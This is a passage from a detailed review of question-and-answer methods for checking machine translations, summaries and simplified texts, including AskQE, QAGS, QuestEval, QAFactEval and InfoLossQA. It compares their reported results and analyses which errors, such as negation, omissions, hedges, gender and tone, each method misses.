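| GPT-4o, improved instruction, majority of three answers | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| XLM-R-large, a much smaller model trained for the task | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini, trained for the task | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.51 |

SynCED-EnDe consists largely of planted errors, and GPT-4o found nearly all of them without any training. GPT-4o did far worse on the WMT21 set, where the changes of meaning are subtler, and even the best trained model reached only 0.51 there. AskQE's results dropped similarly between ContraTICO and BioMQM. How well a method finds planted errors is evidently a poor guide to how well it finds the errors that translation programs make.

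The counts in AskQE's appendix allow a rough comparison. If AskQE correctly rejected at most 27 of the 5,216 segments and was right about 75.75 per cent of the time overall, its MCC on BioMQM was at most about 0.13. The MCC of 0.33 that GPT-4o reached with a bare instruction is clearly better, although the two results aren't strictly comparable because Chopra and colleagues used different texts and languages.

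In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) had professional linguists mark the errors in 600 English-to-Russian translations from WMT24 and WMT25, with three working independently on each translation. Two linguists' marks served as the standard, and the third's were compared with it to measure how well an expert does. Their system, ORBIT, gives a model a short instruction and two worked examples that several experts had agreed on. A larger version merges the reports of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

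| Evaluator | Serious errors found | All errors found | Flagged passages that experts also marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third expert | 65.3% | 46.8% | 44.3% |
| xCOMET-XXL | 33.5% | 18.3% | 36.4% |
| GEMBA-MQM with GPT-5.4 | 45.0% | 24.6% | 43.0% |
| ORBIT with GPT-5.4 | 74.7% | 51.5% | 46.2% |
| ORBIT with three models | 82.0% | 60.3% | 45.8% |

ORBIT found more of the serious errors than an expert did, and the errors it flagged were real about as often. The prompt matters nearly as much as the model, since GPT-5.4 found only 45 per cent of the serious errors with GEMBA-MQM's older prompt. The larger version of ORBIT correctly identified which of two translations had the better MQM score 69.3 per cent of the time, still slightly behind the third expert's 75.3 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro on its own reached 74.7 per cent on that task, and xCOMET-XXL reached 58.3 per cent.

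Popov and colleagues, citing the findings of the WMT25 evaluation task, say that automatic metrics still lag behind experts in locating errors. WMT (2025) divided its test documents into segments of several sentences so that systems could judge each passage in context, a harder setting than AskQE's single sentences. When Popov and colleagues ran ORBIT on WMT25 translations from English into Italian, the larger version found 78.5 per cent of the serious errors that the WMT annotator had marked, while a second annotator found 37.2 per cent. But only about one in ten of the passages that ORBIT flagged matched anything the WMT annotator had marked.

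Most of those unmatched flags could be false alarms, or the annotators could have missed many errors. There is good evidence that hurried annotators miss many. For *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2025), professional translators re-annotated English-to-Russian translations from WMT24 without time pressure and with a more detailed scheme. They spent a median of 6.31 minutes on each segment and found 4.66 errors on average, while the original WMT annotators had spent 34 seconds and found 0.65. Less specialised evaluators who used the WMT scheme with more time found 3.34, so the scheme explains only a small part of the difference.

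Gaps in the expert annotations make any figure for agreement with experts hard to interpret, including AskQE's tau of 0.265. In BioMQM, a single linguist judged each document, and where that person overlooked a mistranslation, AskQE got no credit for detecting it. Repeating the test with several careful annotators per segment might raise AskQE's score, though probably not enough to justify a rule that accepts nearly everything.

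*Beyond Prompts* doesn't include a question-based method, so it can't show whether GPT-5.4 would find more errors by asking questions or by looking for them directly. The closest evidence is TREQA's comparison with GEMBA-MQM on the novels, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better when listing errors and GPT-4o did better when using questions.

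## The same check on summaries and simplified texts

A reader could check a machine summary by reading the whole article, because both are in the same language, but that takes the time the summary should save. Someone with a summary of a long court deposition may never read the original. A patient with a simplified version of a medical paper may have time to read the original but be unable to follow it. Like the neighbour, both readers have only the output to go on.

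The check is easier to run on summaries and simplified texts than on translations, because one model can read both texts and answer in the same language. Since a summary must leave out most of the article, the 2020 checks used only questions about the summary's claims.

### FEQA and QAGS

*FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) gives the example of an article about a woman who died at 117. The article gives 5 March 1898 as her date of birth, but the summary gives it as the date of her death. FEQA hides one phrase of the summary at a time, such as this date, and uses the language model BART to turn the sentence into a question that the hidden phrase answers. BERT then answers the question from the article. The score is the average token F1 between BERT's answers and the hidden phrases.

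Such errors are more common when a program rewrites more. A program called BertSum mostly shortened sentences from the article when trained on CNN and Daily Mail stories, and 95 per cent of annotators' verdicts on its sentences were "faithful". When it was trained on one-sentence BBC summaries, which need far more rewriting, the share fell to 61 per cent, and for two other programs it was about 40. FEQA's scores correlated with the verdicts at 0.320 for CNN and Daily Mail and 0.263 for the BBC. The best measure of word overlap reached 0.133 for CNN and Daily Mail, and no such measure correlated significantly with the verdicts for the BBC.

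Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, built a similar check called QAGS, which answers every question from both texts instead of relying on the hidden phrase. It picks ten phrases from the summary, generates ten candidate questions for each, drops those the summary can't answer, and keeps the 20 most probable. The table applies token F1 to the questions the paper gives for two summaries, one about a knife attack in London and one about the sacred ibises of ancient Egypt.

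| Question | Answer from the article | Answer from the summary | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the attacker have? | a large knife | a knife and a fire extinguisher | 0.33 |
| When was the attack? | Friday | Friday afternoon | 0.67 |
| What is the attacker's name? | Usman Khan | Faisal Khan | 0.50 |
| Where was the attack? | Fishmongers' Hall | Cambridge University building | 0 |
| What did archaeologists use? | hatchery structures | DNA samples | 0 |
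| Who used DNA samples? | no answer | Archaeologists | 0 |
| What are archaeologists using? | DNA samples | DNA samples | 1 |
| Where were the birds found? | six separate catacombs | ancient Egypt | 0 |

The summary of the attack has the wrong name, place and weapons, yet its four answers average 0.38, higher than the 0.25 for the ibis summary, which is essentially right. The ibis summary scored low because BERT gave two wrong answers from the article, and because two correct descriptions of where the birds were found have no word in common. The full set of 20 questions would give different averages, but these faults were not rare. Wang and colleagues checked 400 questions about BBC summaries and found that the model had answered 32.5 per cent of them wrongly from the article. In another 8 per cent, both answers were right but worded too differently for token F1 to match them.

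On CNN and Daily Mail summaries, QAGS correlated with human verdicts at 0.545, compared with 0.297 for the next best measure. On BBC summaries, the correlation was only 0.175, compared with 0.132 for the next best. The BBC summaries are an unusual test because the dataset's creators used each article's opening sentence as its summary and removed it from the article. A summary can therefore contain a first name that the rest of the article never mentions. Wang and colleagues had to put the opening sentence back before anyone could judge the summaries.

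The number of questions mattered more than the quality of the answering model. On CNN and Daily Mail, the correlation rose from 0.416 with five questions per summary to 0.545 with 20 and 0.579 with 50. Using a version of BERT that did better on SQuAD slightly lowered the correlation.

### QuestEval and QAFactEval

Questions from the summary can't show that it left out the main point of the article. For QuestEval, Scialom and colleagues therefore took questions from both texts. Those from the summary give a precision score $P$, the average token F1 between the two sets of answers. Those from the article give a recall score $R$, which depends only on whether the summary answers them at all. If $w_q$ is the weight of question $q$ and $u_q$ is the model's estimate of the probability that the summary doesn't answer it,

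$$R = \frac{\sum_q w_q(1-u_q)}{\sum_q w_q}, \qquad \text{QuestEval} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Ignoring the content of the answer avoids penalising a summary that writes "ACL" for "Association for Computational Linguistics", but a wrong answer then also counts as coverage. In one of their examples, a guard slips at Buckingham Palace, but a faulty summary places the accident at St James's Palace. The summary still answers the question of where the accident happened, so it receives credit under $R$, and only $P$ can reveal the error.

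QuestEval's average correlation with human ratings of consistency, coherence, fluency and relevance was 0.335. BERTScore's was 0.231 when each summary was compared with eleven human-written ones, and 0.118 when it was compared with one. For factual consistency alone, the score based only on questions from the summary had a higher correlation (0.465) than the combined score (0.420), so a reader who mainly fears invented facts would be better served by two separate scores.

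Fabbri and colleagues built QAFactEval by changing one component at a time and keeping the rest fixed. Besides the method of comparing answers, they tested the components below, starting from the best version's accuracy of 77.5 per cent:

| Component | Best version | Alternative | Accuracy with the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases to ask about | All noun phrases | Names only | 66.4% |
| Question writer | BART, trained to turn statements into questions | T5, trained on SQuAD | 67.0% |
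| Answering model | Electra-large | UnifiedQA, the weakest of those tried | 75.7% |
| Questions the summary can't answer | Discard | Keep | 73.8% |

Names did badly mainly because there were too few of them, about three per summary compared with more than ten noun phrases. The best question-writing model produced long, clumsy questions that copied most of their words from the summary, such as "What is Paul Merson not happy with to the England squad last week?" A more fluent model produced "What is Paul Merson not happy with?" The answering model correctly answered the long question with "Townsend's call-up", but answered the short one with a remark that Townsend shouldn't have been in the squad, which matched the expected answer poorly.

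On the final test, QAFactEval averaged 77.8 per cent over six sets of summaries, against 68.2 for QuestEval. The main alternatives were entailment models, which estimate whether the article supports each sentence of the summary without asking questions. The best of these averaged 75.7 per cent, and QAFactEval scored higher on five of the six sets. A combination of QAFactEval and an entailment model, trained on some labelled summaries, reached 79.5 per cent, which suggests that the two methods catch some different errors.

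### Whether the answers point to the right error

A low score is a reason to distrust a summary, but questions are appealing because they should also show which part is wrong. Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022), in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, tested this on 346 summaries in which people had marked which words were wrong. For each name or noun phrase, they compared the results from QuestEval and QAFactEval with the human marks.

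Their simplest baseline flags any phrase containing a noun, number, adjective or pronoun that doesn't occur in the article. They also included DAE, an entailment model that checks each grammatical link between two words. The table gives F1 scores for finding wrong phrases, which are high only if a method catches most of the errors and raises few false alarms. The table leaves out phrases that either question-based check skipped, which helps those checks.

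| Method | BBC, first set | CNN and Daily Mail | BBC, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word lookup | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| DAE | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| QuestEval | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| QAFactEval | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.49 |

Looking up words beat both question-based checks on every set. Scores were low for CNN and Daily Mail partly because only 2 per cent of the phrases there were wrong, compared with 28 per cent in the second BBC set, but looking up words still did at least twice as well on the same texts. The question-based checks also have gaps that the table doesn't show. QAFactEval discards the questions for about 30 per cent of phrases, and about a quarter of the wrong words were verbs, prepositions and other words outside any noun phrase.

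Kamoi and colleagues mainly blame errors that carry over from the summary into the questions. In their example, an article mentions someone who collects matchbox labels, and the summary adds that the person has done so for 15 years. To check the words "matchbox labels", the program generates the question "What have I been collecting for 15 years?" A model that accounts for every detail in the question will label it unanswerable, because the article doesn't mention 15 years. The check then wrongly flags "matchbox labels" as an error.

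Questions often inherited errors from the summaries. In the second BBC set, 93.1 per cent of QAFactEval's questions about faulty summaries contained an invented detail, compared with 44.8 per cent of QuestEval's shorter ones. On CNN and Daily Mail, QAFactEval accepted 92.8 per cent of correct phrases when the question had no inherited error, but 65.4 per cent when it contained an invented detail. Inherited errors can't fully explain why it rejected correct phrases, though, because on the first BBC set it accepted only 29.3 per cent of them even when the questions had no such errors.

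The same fault can make the summary's overall score more accurate. If one invented detail gets into five questions, all five answers may fail to match, and the summary gets the low score it deserves. This helps explain why long, copied questions worked best for Fabbri and colleagues, who graded only whole summaries. A check can therefore correctly reject a summary while giving the reader mostly wrong reasons.

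Shorter questions inherit less from the summary but can be too vague. One summary mentions heavy rain in Cambridgeshire. "Where was there heavy rain?" has one answer in the summary but several in the article, so if a model answers "Norfolk and Lincolnshire", Cambridgeshire will look wrong. To see whether better questions would help, Kamoi and colleagues wrote 2,186 questions for 150 summaries, in short, medium and long versions. None of the three lengths clearly beat QAFactEval's automatic questions. Choosing the best question for each phrase did beat them, but making that choice requires already knowing where the errors are.

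They conclude that developers should prefer entailment models. A long question together with its answer contains nearly the whole sentence, so finding the answer in the article amounts to checking whether the article supports the sentence. An entailment model checks this directly, without comparing two answers. This argument is strong for finding an error but weaker for explaining it, because an entailment model only marks "Faisal Khan" as unsupported, while a question can also find the name the article gives.

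AskQE's questions come from the source text, so they can't inherit a translation error, but they can cause a similar confusion. Suppose the question is "How many tablets should the patient take after breakfast?" and the translation has the right number but leaves out breakfast. A strict model may find no answer, and the sender will suspect the number of tablets. Questions with fewer extra details would reduce this risk but could be too vague.

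### Simplified texts

A simplified text should keep the main content of the original in easier words. Agrawal and Carpuat (2023), in *Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?*, tested this with people instead of an answering model. They took 60 paragraphs from Guardian articles, each with three multiple-choice questions written by people, and had nine programs simplify them. Then 112 native English speakers each read six paragraphs in one version. For each question, they could choose one of four answers, or a fifth option if the text didn't support the question or any of the answers.

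Readers of the originals answered 78.3 per cent of questions correctly, and readers of versions simplified by people answered 77.2 per cent correctly. Among the programs, readers scored highest on MUSS's versions, at 76.1 per cent, and scored 74.4 per cent on those by the ChatGPT of the time. With one reader per question, the gap between the originals and ChatGPT is seven questions out of 180, so it could easily be chance. Readers scored only about 20 per cent on versions by the worst program, which deleted and invented a great deal.

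Agrawal and Carpuat stress that readers marked at least 14 per cent of questions as unanswerable even when the text came from the best program. But readers also marked 12 to 14 per cent of questions about human-written texts as unanswerable, so most of these cases probably come from hard questions and cautious readers. Good results also don't prove that a text is complete. In one example, the original describes drones that inspect pipelines, telephone lines and bridges, and the simplified version leaves out the pipelines. The correct answer to the question about the drones mentions only bridges and telephone lines, so readers of either version can get it right.

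Automating the study worked only in part. When a model called UnifiedQA was given the same test, its ranking of the programs correlated with the human readers' ranking at 0.838, or 0.744 without the worst program, but it couldn't distinguish programs of similar quality. QAFactEval, which generates its own questions, reached a correlation of 0.395 at best, which is weak and, with only eight programs, could be chance.

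*InfoLossQA* (Trienes, Joseph and colleagues, 2024) uses questions for another purpose, to tell lay readers what a simplified text left out. GPT-4 simplified the abstracts of 104 clinical trials. Linguistics students then compared each version with the original, imagining a patient who might benefit from understanding the trial, and wrote 1,000 questions and answers about the missing information.

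One abstract says that electrical muscle stimulation during arm exercise improved an artery's function. The simplified version says it improved "arm function", which a patient would take to mean a stronger or more mobile arm. Such vague wording accounted for 74 per cent of the questions, and complete deletions for the other 26 per cent. About 42 per cent of the questions concerned a trial's methods and only 3.5 per cent its conclusions.

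A question for this purpose has to make sense to someone who has seen only the simplified text. "On what timeframes does EMS improve training?" does (EMS is the electrical stimulation), but "Did EMS improve training in acute and chronic applications?" doesn't, because that reader has no reason to think of those two categories. AskQE's questions don't have to meet this requirement, since the sender knows the source text.

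Trienes and colleagues had several models attempt the same task. Of GPT-4's questions, 58.5 per cent were about information missing from the simplified text and 33 per cent were about information it stated only vaguely. The text already answered the remaining 8.5 per cent, compared with 46.1 per cent of Llama 2 70B's questions. GPT-4's own answers were 94 per cent correct, but half of them contained a lot of unexplained jargon, which makes them unsuitable for lay readers.

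GPT-4 also missed 68.4 per cent of what the students had asked about. A second method, which follows the advice of Kamoi and colleagues, did better. It splits the original into atomic facts, uses an entailment model to find those that the simplified text neither supports nor contradicts, and then writes questions about them. It recovered 42.9 per cent of the students' questions at least partly, but it used 16.5 questions per abstract, compared with the students' 9.6. No method could have matched the students fully, because two students who read the same abstract often marked different passages. Trienes and colleagues didn't test whether the questions help patients understand a trial.

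### Newer checks in medicine and law

All four summary checks relied on models such as BERT, BART and T5, so QAFactEval's two-point lead over entailment models is weak evidence of which approach works better today. Entailment models have also improved. *Discourse-Driven Evaluation*, a 2025 study of long summaries, includes AlignScore, which cuts the article into passages, scores each summary sentence against all of them, keeps the highest score for each sentence, and averages those scores. One false sentence in a long summary can therefore barely lower the average, as can one wrong answer in AskQE.

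That study also used GPT-4o as a judge. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which examines how rewording the instructions affects such judges, includes a typical prompt. The model receives the source and the summary and rates consistency from 1 to 5, where 4 allows "minor inaccuracies". A 4 doesn't show whether the inaccuracy is in a date or a dose. *SAUCE* (2026) argues that judges often overlook small contradictions when a summary reads well, and it checks separate facts with an entailment model instead. Its evidence for this weakness comes from papers published in 2024, so current models may not have the same weakness.

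In medicine, summaries and simplified texts need different rules about outside knowledge. *AgenticSum* (2026) summarises clinical notes and has a model mark every statement in the summary that the note doesn't explicitly support. The prompt forbids the model from using clinical knowledge or plausible inference. This rule suits patient records, where including a likely diagnosis that nobody made is a serious error. A plain-language summary of a study, however, may properly explain what a placebo is, even though the original was written for readers who already know. *PlainQAFact* (2025) checks such summaries by asking and answering questions, and it also searches for supporting text so that it can check explanations the original lacks.

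Lawyers can use these checks too, but some versions require more than the generated text. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes a method by Xu and Ashley in which a language model writes and grades questions about summaries of court cases. The method takes the correct answers from a human-written summary, so it can compare programs but can't help someone who has no such summary. The paper's own system, for depositions, uses a list of key facts to help people compare two summaries or improve one.

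*LongSumEval* (2026) keeps QuestEval's two directions but uses large language models, and it turns the results into feedback for revising the summary. For questions from the summary, a pair of answers scores 0 unless its similarity exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, "Usman Khan" and "Faisal Khan" would no longer get half marks. For questions from the source, the score is the share that can be answered from the summary, so a wrong answer still counts towards coverage. Better models don't remove the problem that Kamoi and colleagues found, because a question written from a faulty summary can still contain the fault.

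## Errors that the questions miss

Suppose an English leaflet says "Do not take the tablets with milk", and the Spanish translation leaves out the "not". AskQE catches this error only if four conditions hold:

1. A question touches the error. "How many tablets should the patient take?" doesn't.
2. The error survives into the text from which the model answers, which for AskQE is the backtranslation.
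3. The two answers differ. If the question is what the patient should not take with the tablets, a careless model might pick out "milk" from both texts.
4. The comparison registers the difference. "Do not take with milk" and "take with milk" share so many words that their token F1 is 0.75.

An error is caught only if four conditions are met: it is still visible in the backtranslation, a question covers it, the answers then differ, and the comparison detects the difference. The chance of catching an error is the product of the four probabilities, each calculated only among errors that met the earlier conditions. Ki and colleagues measured the first, finding that GPT-4 could still identify 90.2 per cent of the altered meanings in the backtranslations. The other three figures, 80, 90 and 90 per cent respectively, are assumptions.

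$$\underbrace{0.80}_{\text{assumed}} \times \underbrace{0.902}_{\text{measured}} \times \underbrace{0.90}_{\text{assumed}} \times \underbrace{0.90}_{\text{assumed}} \approx 0.58$$

The check would miss about four in ten of these errors, although no stage fails more than one time in five. If a paragraph contains 30 details and there are only ten questions, the questions touch one in three errors and the check catches only 24 per cent of all errors. If the questions touched every error, the check would still catch only 73 per cent.

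Ki and colleagues report average scores for the errors they planted, not how many of those errors changed an answer, so their tables can't replace the three assumptions. The tables do show which kinds of error lower the score most.

### Scores for each kind of planted error

The table gives means over the five languages, with Llama-3 70B writing and answering the questions. The last column gives BT-Score, which does not use questions.

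| Planted error | Token F1 | Exact match | BT-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 0.815 | 0.682 | 0.921 |
| Word order | 0.805 | 0.669 | 0.905 |
| Synonym | 0.801 | 0.663 | 0.917 |
| Intensifier | 0.795 | 0.654 | 0.915 |
| Harmless addition | 0.788 | 0.646 | 0.916 |
| Harmful addition | 0.785 | 0.639 | 0.899 |
| Omission | 0.708 | 0.577 | 0.891 |
| Altered meaning | 0.496 | 0.384 | 0.872 |

Altered meanings lower the score more than omissions or harmful additions do. If a correct answer scores about 0.82 and a ruined one scores 0, each ruined answer lowers the score of an average sentence by about 0.24. An altered meaning therefore lowers the score more than a misspelling does, by the equivalent of 1.3 ruined answers per sentence. For omissions, the difference is a little under one ruined answer for every two sentences, and for harmful additions it is one for every eight. These equivalents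 are rough because many wrong answers still get partial marks.

The good result for altered meanings covers only the two changes GPT-4o was told to make, which were adding or removing a "not" and replacing a word with its opposite. None of the eight kinds of error tested is a wrong number, date or name. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) has separate categories for all three, as well as for gender, pronouns and tense, among others. AskQE would probably do well on numbers, since about a quarter of its questions ask for a quantity, but its published scores don't show this.

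Language models also seem to make few of the errors that AskQE detects best. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) used GPT-5.6-Terra to judge whether the main clause of each translation matched the source in being affirmative or negative. The models' translations mostly matched, though slightly less often when the source sentence was negative.

### Additions and changes of degree

According to Ki and colleagues, AskQE can detect additions that introduce a new meaning but struggles with harmless additions and intensifiers. The scores hardly support this distinction. For Spanish, harmful additions average 0.809 and harmless ones 0.814. Across the five languages the gap is 0.003, and in French and Hindi the harmful additions score slightly higher.

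Token F1 is part of the problem. Suppose the source answer has $s$ words and the error adds, removes or replaces $k$ words. The scores are then

$$\text{added: } \frac{2s}{2s+k} \qquad \text{removed: } \frac{2(s-k)}{2s-k} \qquad \text{replaced: } \frac{s-k}{s}.$$

Token F1 is 0.83 if two words are added to a five-word answer, 0.75 if two are omitted and 0.60 if two are replaced. It therefore penalizes additions least, even when the extra words appear in the answer.

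A stricter comparison doesn't solve this. Exact match gives no credit for a partly correct answer, yet its scores for harmful and harmless additions differ by only 0.007, so harmful additions must have changed hardly any more answers than harmless ones.

The BT-Score column suggests that the backtranslations often contained the added words but the questions didn't ask about them. BT-Score is lower for harmful additions than for harmless ones in all five languages. Length may explain some of this difference, because GPT-4o could add only one or two words for a harmless addition but had no such limit for a harmful one.

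Whether a question catches an error also depends on its form. In the example about real-name registration for transit cards, the open question caught the added address that the yes/no question missed.

Token F1 gives the two answers to the open question, "Real-name registration" and "Registration with real name and address", a score of 0.25, but the translation error doesn't cause most of the shortfall. Deleting punctuation turns "real-name" into "realname", so the answers share only the word "registration". A correct translation that came back as "Registration with real name" would still have scored only 0.33, so the added address lowers the score by just 0.08.

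In another example, GPT-4o changed "or if you have high blood pressure" to refer to very high blood pressure in the Spanish. The output answer was "very high blood pressure", which scores 0.86 against the source answer. The questions exposed the change, but Ki and colleagues class all such intensifiers as minor. If the fragment came from a list of people who should stay at home, a reader with moderately high blood pressure could wrongly think the advice didn't apply to them.

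### Hedges, conditions and other small changes

Short factual answers tend to leave out the words that limit a statement, such as "may", "if" and "not". In these invented examples, both texts give the same answer to the first question but different answers to the second.

| Source text | What the translation says | Question that misses the change | Question that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tablets may prevent a relapse. | The tablets prevent a relapse. | What do the tablets prevent? | Is it certain that the tablets prevent a relapse? |
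| Stop taking the tablets if a rash appears. | Stop taking the tablets. A rash may appear. | What should the patient stop taking? | When should the patient stop taking them? |
| Patients who have not had the vaccine should wait outside. | Patients who have had the vaccine should wait outside. | Where should the patients wait? | Who should wait outside? |
| The clinic has tested all its staff. | The clinic will test all its staff. | Who gets a test? | Have the tests taken place? |
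| The prevalence of diabetes was 10 per cent. | The incidence of diabetes was 10 per cent. | What was the figure for diabetes? | What does the figure measure? |

The last row confuses two medical terms that are close in meaning: prevalence counts everyone who has a disease, while incidence counts new cases.

AskQE's published scores don't separate out such changes, so it is unknown how often it misses them. It may well ask few questions about when an instruction applies, though the evidence for this is indirect. The worked example that shows Llama how to write questions turns "but if you have the cough" into the fact "You have the cough", dropping the "if", and Llama may follow that example. In the version of AskQE that used semantic roles, GPT-4o labelled only one condition in all 971 sentences.

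When a check misses errors in hedges and obligations, the backtranslation may be more at fault than the questions. In Oksanen's experiment, most weakened obligations no longer showed in the backtranslation after training, so no question could have exposed them.

The evidence on negation is more encouraging, but it covers only main clauses. In the vaccine example, the lost "not" belongs to a clause that describes the patients, so the result of *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* doesn't apply. AskQE's low scores for altered meanings don't show whether questions catch this kind of error either, because they average over all the reversals GPT-4o made, whichever clause they were in.

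Other automatic methods also struggle with tense. None of the metrics tested in *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026), including COMET, MetricX and GEMBA, reliably detected a wrong tense or a substituted title or rank. A question about when something happened might be better at catching a wrong tense, provided the model generates one.

Gender is harder to check because the English backtranslation may not show it. A Spanish translation has to use either *el doctor* or *la doctora*, but both are backtranslated as "the doctor". The choice isn't always an error, and *FairQE* (2026), a system for reducing gender bias in quality estimation, instructs its model to penalise a wrong gender only where the source specifies one. If the English leaflet refers to the doctor as "she", the masculine form is wrong, but the answer to "Whom should the patient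 ask?" is still "the doctor" in both the leaflet and the backtranslation.

Tone can disappear in the same way. Spanish has an informal *tú* and a formal *usted*, but English uses "you" for both, so a message that addresses an elderly patient too casually may look fine when translated back into English. Automatic metrics may also miss this. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) found that, across four language pairs, they agreed rather well with human judgments overall but were poor at capturing the wrong tone and the relative importance of words.

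### Errors in real medical translations

These questions can't be settled with BioMQM, because its marked errors include few additions, only 11 errors of tone and no omissions. AskQE's ability to detect natural omissions therefore remains untested.

Ki and colleagues also counted each type of error in the segments where AskQE's verdict differed from the experts'. These segments contained 68 per cent of the spelling errors, 49 per cent of the mistranslations, 45 per cent of the wrong terms and 25 per cent of the additions. Because AskQE apparently accepted nearly every segment, these figures mostly reflect how often each type of error occurred in segments that the experts rejected. The low figure for additions therefore doesn't show that AskQE is best at finding them.

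Ki and colleagues compare AskQE with other metrics and conclude that it is weaker on spelling and stronger on style and mistranslation, but this is also doubtful. Against MetricX, AskQE did both best and worst on the same three types of error, which are simply the most common in the data: spelling, mistranslation and phrasing that doesn't read fluently.

*ACES* (2022), a collection of test cases for translation metrics, can be used to test larger omissions than the one or two words that GPT-4o removed. A program deletes a phrase from a source sentence and translates both the full and the shortened versions. The translation of the shortened version then serves as a translation of the full sentence that reads fluently but lacks a phrase. Pairing the shortened source with the full translation produces an addition instead. The test set covers 46 languages, so it could also show whether a question-based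 check misses more errors in some languages than in others.

### How TREQA fails

TREQA's failures are easier to trace, because Fernandes and colleagues examined by hand cases where it disagreed with experts about which of two literary translations was better. Qwen2.5-72B had written and answered the questions. They found three kinds of failure: questions that missed or repeated the errors, answers the model paraphrased or inferred, and cases where the experts' preference was ambiguous.

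The TREQA paper doesn't report how many cases were of each kind, so it's unclear whether a developer should improve the questions or the answers first. The ambiguous cases may not be TREQA's mistakes. TREQA also works directly from the English translations, so its failures don't include errors that a backtranslation erased. AskQE can fail because of backtranslation as well as bad questions and bad answers.

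Source-only questions miss errors partly because most models evidently can't tell from the source alone where a translation is likely to go wrong. Fernandes and colleagues compared the number of questions about each text with the number of errors that experts had marked. The two numbers were most closely related when the model saw a reference translation but not the competing translations. The relationship was consistently weaker when the model saw only the source, except with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

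### Asking more questions, or different ones

The obvious way to catch additions is to write questions from the translation as well as the source. This may be increasingly necessary, since *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) notes that text added by language models may still be partly connected to the source, which makes it harder to detect than the repetitive nonsense that translation programs sometimes produce.

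QuestEval and LongSumEval already generate questions in both directions for summaries. The argument for doing the same with translations is good, but there seems to be no published test of it. The problem that Kamoi and colleagues found with summaries would probably recur, since questions written from a faulty text can repeat its errors. If the model wrote the questions from a backtranslation, it would also write some about words that only the second translation program had added.

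Running the question writer several times and pooling the questions is simpler. If each set has an 80 per cent chance of covering the missing "not" in the milk warning, two independent sets have a 96 per cent chance, which raises the overall chance of catching the error from 58 to 70 per cent. In practice the gain is smaller, because the same model tends to overlook the same details each time. Extra questions also create more chances for a false alarm.

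The best evidence for asking more questions comes from summaries, where using more questions made QAGS scores agree more closely with human judgments. The evidence from translation is weaker. Fernandes and colleagues ran TREQA several times but scored each run separately instead of pooling the questions, and a sender can't know which run is best.

A third remedy is to show the model the translation before it writes the questions. This helped TREQA mostly when the model saw two competing translations at once, but a sender normally has only one. Fernandes and colleagues also tried showing Qwen2.5-72B one translation at a time and pooling the questions. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which TREQA agreed with the experts.

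| Texts | Translations hidden | One translation shown at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Literary paragraphs, with a reference | 64.4 | 60.0 |
| Literary paragraphs, source only | 57.8 | 54.4 |
| German novels | 44.7 | 43.3 |
| French novels | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| Russian novels | 57.3 | 57.3 |

Showing a single translation never improved the result. The differences were small and came from literary texts translated into English, so the effect might be different for a health message translated from English. But these results give a sender no reason to expect a benefit.

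### Using a second method as well

Adding a second method has better support, because other methods respond to some errors that AskQE's questions miss. In Ki and colleagues' planted-error test, xCOMET, MetricX and BT-Score scored harmful additions as worse than harmless ones in all five languages, while AskQE with token F1 did so in only three.

Ki and colleagues suggest saving time by running an ordinary quality score first and asking questions only about translations that score poorly. MetricX, one such score, took two minutes to score 971 translations, while the question-based AskQE took an hour and 16 minutes on eight graphics cards. But this adds a fifth condition, since a serious error is never checked with questions if the translation scores well. If the score catches half of the errors and the questions catch 58 per cent, independently of each other, then requiring both to flag a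 translation, as this arrangement does, catches 29 per cent of the errors. Accepting a flag from either method catches 79 per cent, but also passes on the false alarms of both.

The second method needs to detect the errors that the questions miss, and the evidence on omissions is mixed. *M2PO* (2025), a study of how to train translation models, tested quality estimation systems on the HalOmi benchmark. When the test included partial omissions, performance fell by 11.6 points for KIWI-XXL and 10.8 for xCOMET. However, *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* found that COMET, xCOMET and MetricX adequately detected missing subjects and objects. A missing subject may be easier to notice than a missing detail, and some of the metrics in that study could compare the output with a reference translation, which a sender doesn't have.

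Asking a language model to look for errors directly can cover some of the small changes that short answers leave out. Chopra and colleagues wrote improved instructions for GPT-4o that list safety risks, names, numbers and reversed or weakened statements. Another version mentions changes in modal strength, such as "should" in place of "must". Compared with a short instruction, the longer list improved GPT-4o's results on the WMT21 translations but made them worse on those from WMT22. Chopra and colleagues don't give results for each category, so it is unclear whether the list helped with weakened statements.

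The closest tests of combining metrics come from work on summaries. *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?* (2022) removed one type of factual error at a time from its test data and found that different metrics depended on different types. Two metrics that were poor at detecting wrong names were better at detecting faulty links between sentences, so the study suggests combining metrics. Fabbri and colleagues combined questions with an entailment model, but the gain was small and required labelled summaries. A hospital could run the same experiment on its own leaflets if its translators first marked the errors in a few hundred of them, including omissions, which BioMQM lacks.

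## What people decide when they see the answers

A sender can also ignore AskQE's score and decide from the questions and answers. Ki and colleagues tested how well people do this. They recruited 73 people in the United States who spoke fluent English and little or no Spanish. They excluded one who failed both attention checks, leaving 72.

Each participant judged 20 Spanish translations of English announcements about COVID-19. They first saw only the English sentence and its translation, decided whether to share the translation as it was with a Spanish-speaking neighbour or have a bilingual person review it, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Then they saw the same sentence with one kind of feedback and answered again. Eighteen people tried each of the four kinds of feedback, and each person got the same kind throughout.

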